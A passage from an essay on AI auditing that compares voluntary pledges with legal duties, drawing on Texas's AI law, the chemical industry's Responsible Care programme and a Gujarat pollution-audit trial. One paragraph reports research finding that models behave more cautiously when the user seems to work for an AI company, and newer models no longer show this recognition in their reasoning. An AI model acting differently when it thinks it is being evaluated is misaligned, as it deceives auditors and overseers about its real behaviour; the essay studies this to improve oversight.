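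The two laws do better on publication, and companies within their scope cannot opt out. But the laws do no better on oversight of auditors. AIUC at least accredits its auditors, whatever its own conflicts of interest, while neither law appoints anyone to inspect the auditors working under it.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is through a purchase contract. If an employer writes a yearly audit into its contract for the CV tool, the vendor owes the employer that audit even though no law requires it. In an older example, the payment card companies wrote a security standard for handling card data, and shops accept it in their contracts with banks because they cannot take cards otherwise. Nevada later passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of the standard.

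A government that buys AI can set such conditions for many suppliers at once without passing a law. An insurer can make a certificate a condition of cover, as AIUC does. In all these cases the vendor can still refuse, but it then loses the customer or goes without insurance. The customer or insurer also decides how strictly to enforce the conditions, and an employer that likes the CV tool has little reason to complain on behalf of the applicants it wrongly rejected.

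A legislature can go further by referring to the standard in a statute. It can require companies to follow the standard, presume that companies that follow it comply with the law, as the EU does, or give those companies a defence in court. It must also choose whether the statute refers to a fixed edition of the standard or to whichever edition is current. Texas gives companies a defence and refers to the current edition.

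### Texas and the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a companion "profile" for generative AI. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, gives companies a legal reason to follow both. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves, but it doesn't require audits.

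In its summary of the Act's "safe harbors", DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with the NIST profile as a defence in itself. The wording of the Act is narrower. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways, and the profile matters for only one of them. In symbols, the company has this defence if

$$F \lor T \lor G \lor (N \land R)$$

where $F$ means that it discovered the violation through feedback from someone else, $T$ through testing, $G$ by following a state agency's guidelines, and $R$ through an internal review. $N$ means that it substantially complies with the profile or another recognised risk framework. $N$ on its own is not enough.

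A vendor that follows the profile carefully but learns of a violation from the attorney general's letter has no defence under this clause, although it would have one under DLA Piper's summary. If a vendor's own testers find the violation, the clause protects it even if it has never opened the profile. The clause therefore gives companies a fairly weak reason to adopt a whole framework, since following the profile helps only when they find the problem through some other kind of internal review, such as a lawyer reading the design documents.

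The liability is also modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and a company owes no penalty if it fixes a violation within 60 days of being told about it, documents the repair and changes its policies. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues. Disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate, so the CV tool's ratio of 0.6 for Black analyst applicants would not establish a violation in Texas. The defence would therefore be of little use to this vendor, because its risk of liability is already low.

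Because the Act refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, NIST can update it without a vote in the Texas Legislature, which meets in regular session only every second year. But NIST could also delete its guidance on bias, which would change the defence available in Texas. The Act provides for no auditor or certificate, so a court would decide what "substantially complies" means, and only if the attorney general sued. The Act also overrides local rules on the use of AI, so Houston or Austin could not require hiring audits like New York City's.

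### Responsible Care: a pledge without an outside check

AI audits are too new for good evidence on whether voluntary standards change what companies do, but the chemical industry has a longer record. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of chemical companies fell sharply. In 1989 the main US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on plants' emissions. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

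King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies. Federal law already required these plants to report their toxic releases. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A plant's score was essentially

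$$\text{relative emissions} = E - E^*$$

where $E$ is what it released and $E^*$ is the estimate. A positive score meant that the plant was dirtier than comparable ones.

Larger companies, better-known companies and those with higher scores were more likely to belong to the programme. After 1990, members improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test relies only on the few companies that joined or left, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study is decent evidence against a large benefit and much weaker evidence that the programme did harm.

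King and Lenox caution that members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier than they were. They also note that their study didn't measure accidents or worker safety, where the programme may have done more good. They add that the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. The programme may have helped by drawing attention to non-members, whose progress sped up after 1990.

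King and Lenox argue that the result was disappointing because companies could join for the reputation and skip the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as a general weakness of self-regulation, since the whole industry often suffers when one company behaves badly. King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with nuclear power operators, whose industry body had reportedly reduced the risk of accidents. A federal regulator backed that body and could order a shutdown.

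The trade association later replaced the programme's codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to a spokesman cited in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in the programme's improvement. King also argues that effective schemes have impartial checks on compliance, and pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. A voluntary scheme can evidently acquire an outside check, but in this case that took more than a decade and unfavourable data.

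The White House accord on AI shares two weaknesses with Responsible Care, since companies write their own internal standards and no one can expel a signatory. But the accord's signatories are to hire outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not require at first. The bigger difference is in the data. King and Lenox used ten years of compulsory, comparable figures from members and non-members, and AI developers publish nothing like them, so nobody could repeat the study for AI. We should expect voluntary AI schemes without sanctions to attract some companies that join to deflect criticism, but we can't yet measure how many.

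### Gujarat: a duty with corrupted audits

Audits can be dishonest even when they are compulsory. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The safeguards seem strict even compared with the newest AI laws. Auditors needed a science or engineering background, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant without an audit risked closure. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than an auditor would spend taking the measurements.

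Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the state's regulator. Their trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
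- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the auditor or the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many of their figures fell just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining.

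The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants slightly above it had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

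Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They also measured the effects over only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

Both groups of plants were under a legal duty, so the trial did not test whether a duty works better than a pledge. It did show that legally required audits can be nearly worthless if the audited company picks the auditor. Illinois will let developers pick their auditors. It forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer could get a similar effect by choosing an auditor known for leniency, as Gujarat's plants did.

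The reform would be easier to copy for some AI audits than for others. For the CV tool, a back-check would be cheap because a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the vendor's raw records. Frontier models would be harder to back-check because auditors have no agreed method for measuring whether a model would help with a weapon, as laboratories have for measuring sulphur dioxide. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and most could do roughly the same work.

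The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund AI evaluators, much as the central fund did in Gujarat. The paper's main criticism is that AI safety claims still depend on tests by the company itself or by assessors it selected. This is the AI proposal closest to what the trial tested, although the trial gives no reason to think that accreditation or funding alone would be enough.

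### Methods and staff for frontier audits

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should mirror the development team role by role. If nobody on the audit team understands reinforcement learning, for example, the team cannot audit that part of the training. He also wants auditors to have access to people more than to documents, because an auditor with a million files may make no more progress than one with none. Krywko reports these views in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026).

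A proposal in Massachusetts would give independent verification organisations advance access to models and the power to question developers. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) finds that there aren't enough skilled people to staff a system that strong, and that training them may take longer than many expect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, likewise concludes that the state must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". By the time the study was published, one of its thirteen writers had gone to work for Anthropic and one of its advisers for OpenAI. Two people are a tiny sample, but auditors will have to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies they audit.

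Some of the methods are also inadequate. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, but its argument about timing holds regardless.

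A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt.

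Gujarat's regulator had a similar problem, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters just for the day. Unannounced back-checks helped. Chiodo wants similar checks for AI, which would sample a model's behaviour when there is no sign of a test. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use would reveal new dangers before they cause harm. Both may be right, in which case an auditor would need both unannounced sampling and deliberate stress tests, which would require even more staff.

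Qualified evaluators must also be acceptable to the people who rely on them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worked on catastrophic risks from AI. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls working inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays to find criticism harder. An evaluator close enough to the developers to understand them may therefore struggle to remain independent, while an outsider may lack the knowledge to ask good questions. Assigning evaluators at random for fixed terms might reduce this tension, but only if there are enough of them to rotate.

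### A duty or a pledge?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedding outside evaluators who could publish their findings, subject to redactions for security, legal privilege and proprietary information. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to act, but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise.

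The pledge therefore produced outside assessments in about two months, faster than any of the laws. It also let OpenAI measure itself against the looser promise instead of the stricter one, which a statute would not have allowed.

California's SB 53 makes the opposite trade-off. It requires safety frameworks, makes large developers report certain incidents, and protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into obligations the state can enforce. But the law does not require audits, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification the state may enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, since a regulator that reads only what a company publishes will have trouble noticing violations the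 company doesn't disclose.

Experience with other audit duties is mixed. The largest online platforms published audit reports in the first round under the EU's Digital Services Act, while in New York City investigators found audits from fewer than 5% of the employers they checked. One plausible reason for the difference is that anyone can see which platforms have 45 million users, while only the employer knows how much weight it gives to a tool. Legislators who want a duty to work should probably tie it to facts that outsiders can check. (Illinois's thresholds, for computing power and revenue, are somewhere in between.)

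Meta's advertising system offers the closest comparison of a legal duty and a voluntary commitment within one company. The researchers' hair-product advert came close to the estimated baseline where the court settlement's targets applied, but not under Meta's voluntary extension to job and credit adverts. Using the same company, technology and advert rules out many rival explanations. But the test was small, and the two settings differed in both legal duty and published target, so a voluntary scheme with public numbers might have done nearly as well.

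### False reassurance and frozen tests

King and Lenox describe how a weak voluntary standard can be worse than none. Without the standard, companies respond to public pressure in visibly different ways, and outsiders can pick out the careless ones. Once all of them display the same badge, outsiders can no longer tell them apart. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. An AI developer could do the same with a favourable audit, especially in California under SB 813.

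An imposed standard may require the wrong test for years. If a legislature had ordered developers in 2024 to have outsiders test the final version of each model before release, companies would have complied, but by Apollo's account the audits would still have missed the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Carnegie study describes the general dilemma that governments may entrench an ineffective policy if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by collecting evidence first, requiring companies to disclose what they do.

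The two risks don't match the labels "voluntary" and "imposed" exactly, however. New York City's department replaced a faulty test between two drafts within three months, while ISO has to review a voluntary standard only every five years. Whatever its legal status, a text stays unchanged when nobody has both the power and a reason to revise it. Legislatures can guard against this by setting an expiry date, as the federal draft bill does, or by referring to the current edition of an outside standard, as Texas does. The second method gives the body that writes the standard considerable power over the law, so it matters who controls that body.

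Another option is for a statute to set the rules on auditor selection, payment, access and publication, and leave the tests to a body that revises them in public. Test methods for frontier models become obsolete, sometimes within months, but new models will not make obsolete the kind of rules introduced by the Gujarat reforms, which changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor. An auditor with an outdated test might still miss a danger, but it would have no client to please by keeping quiet about the test's limits.
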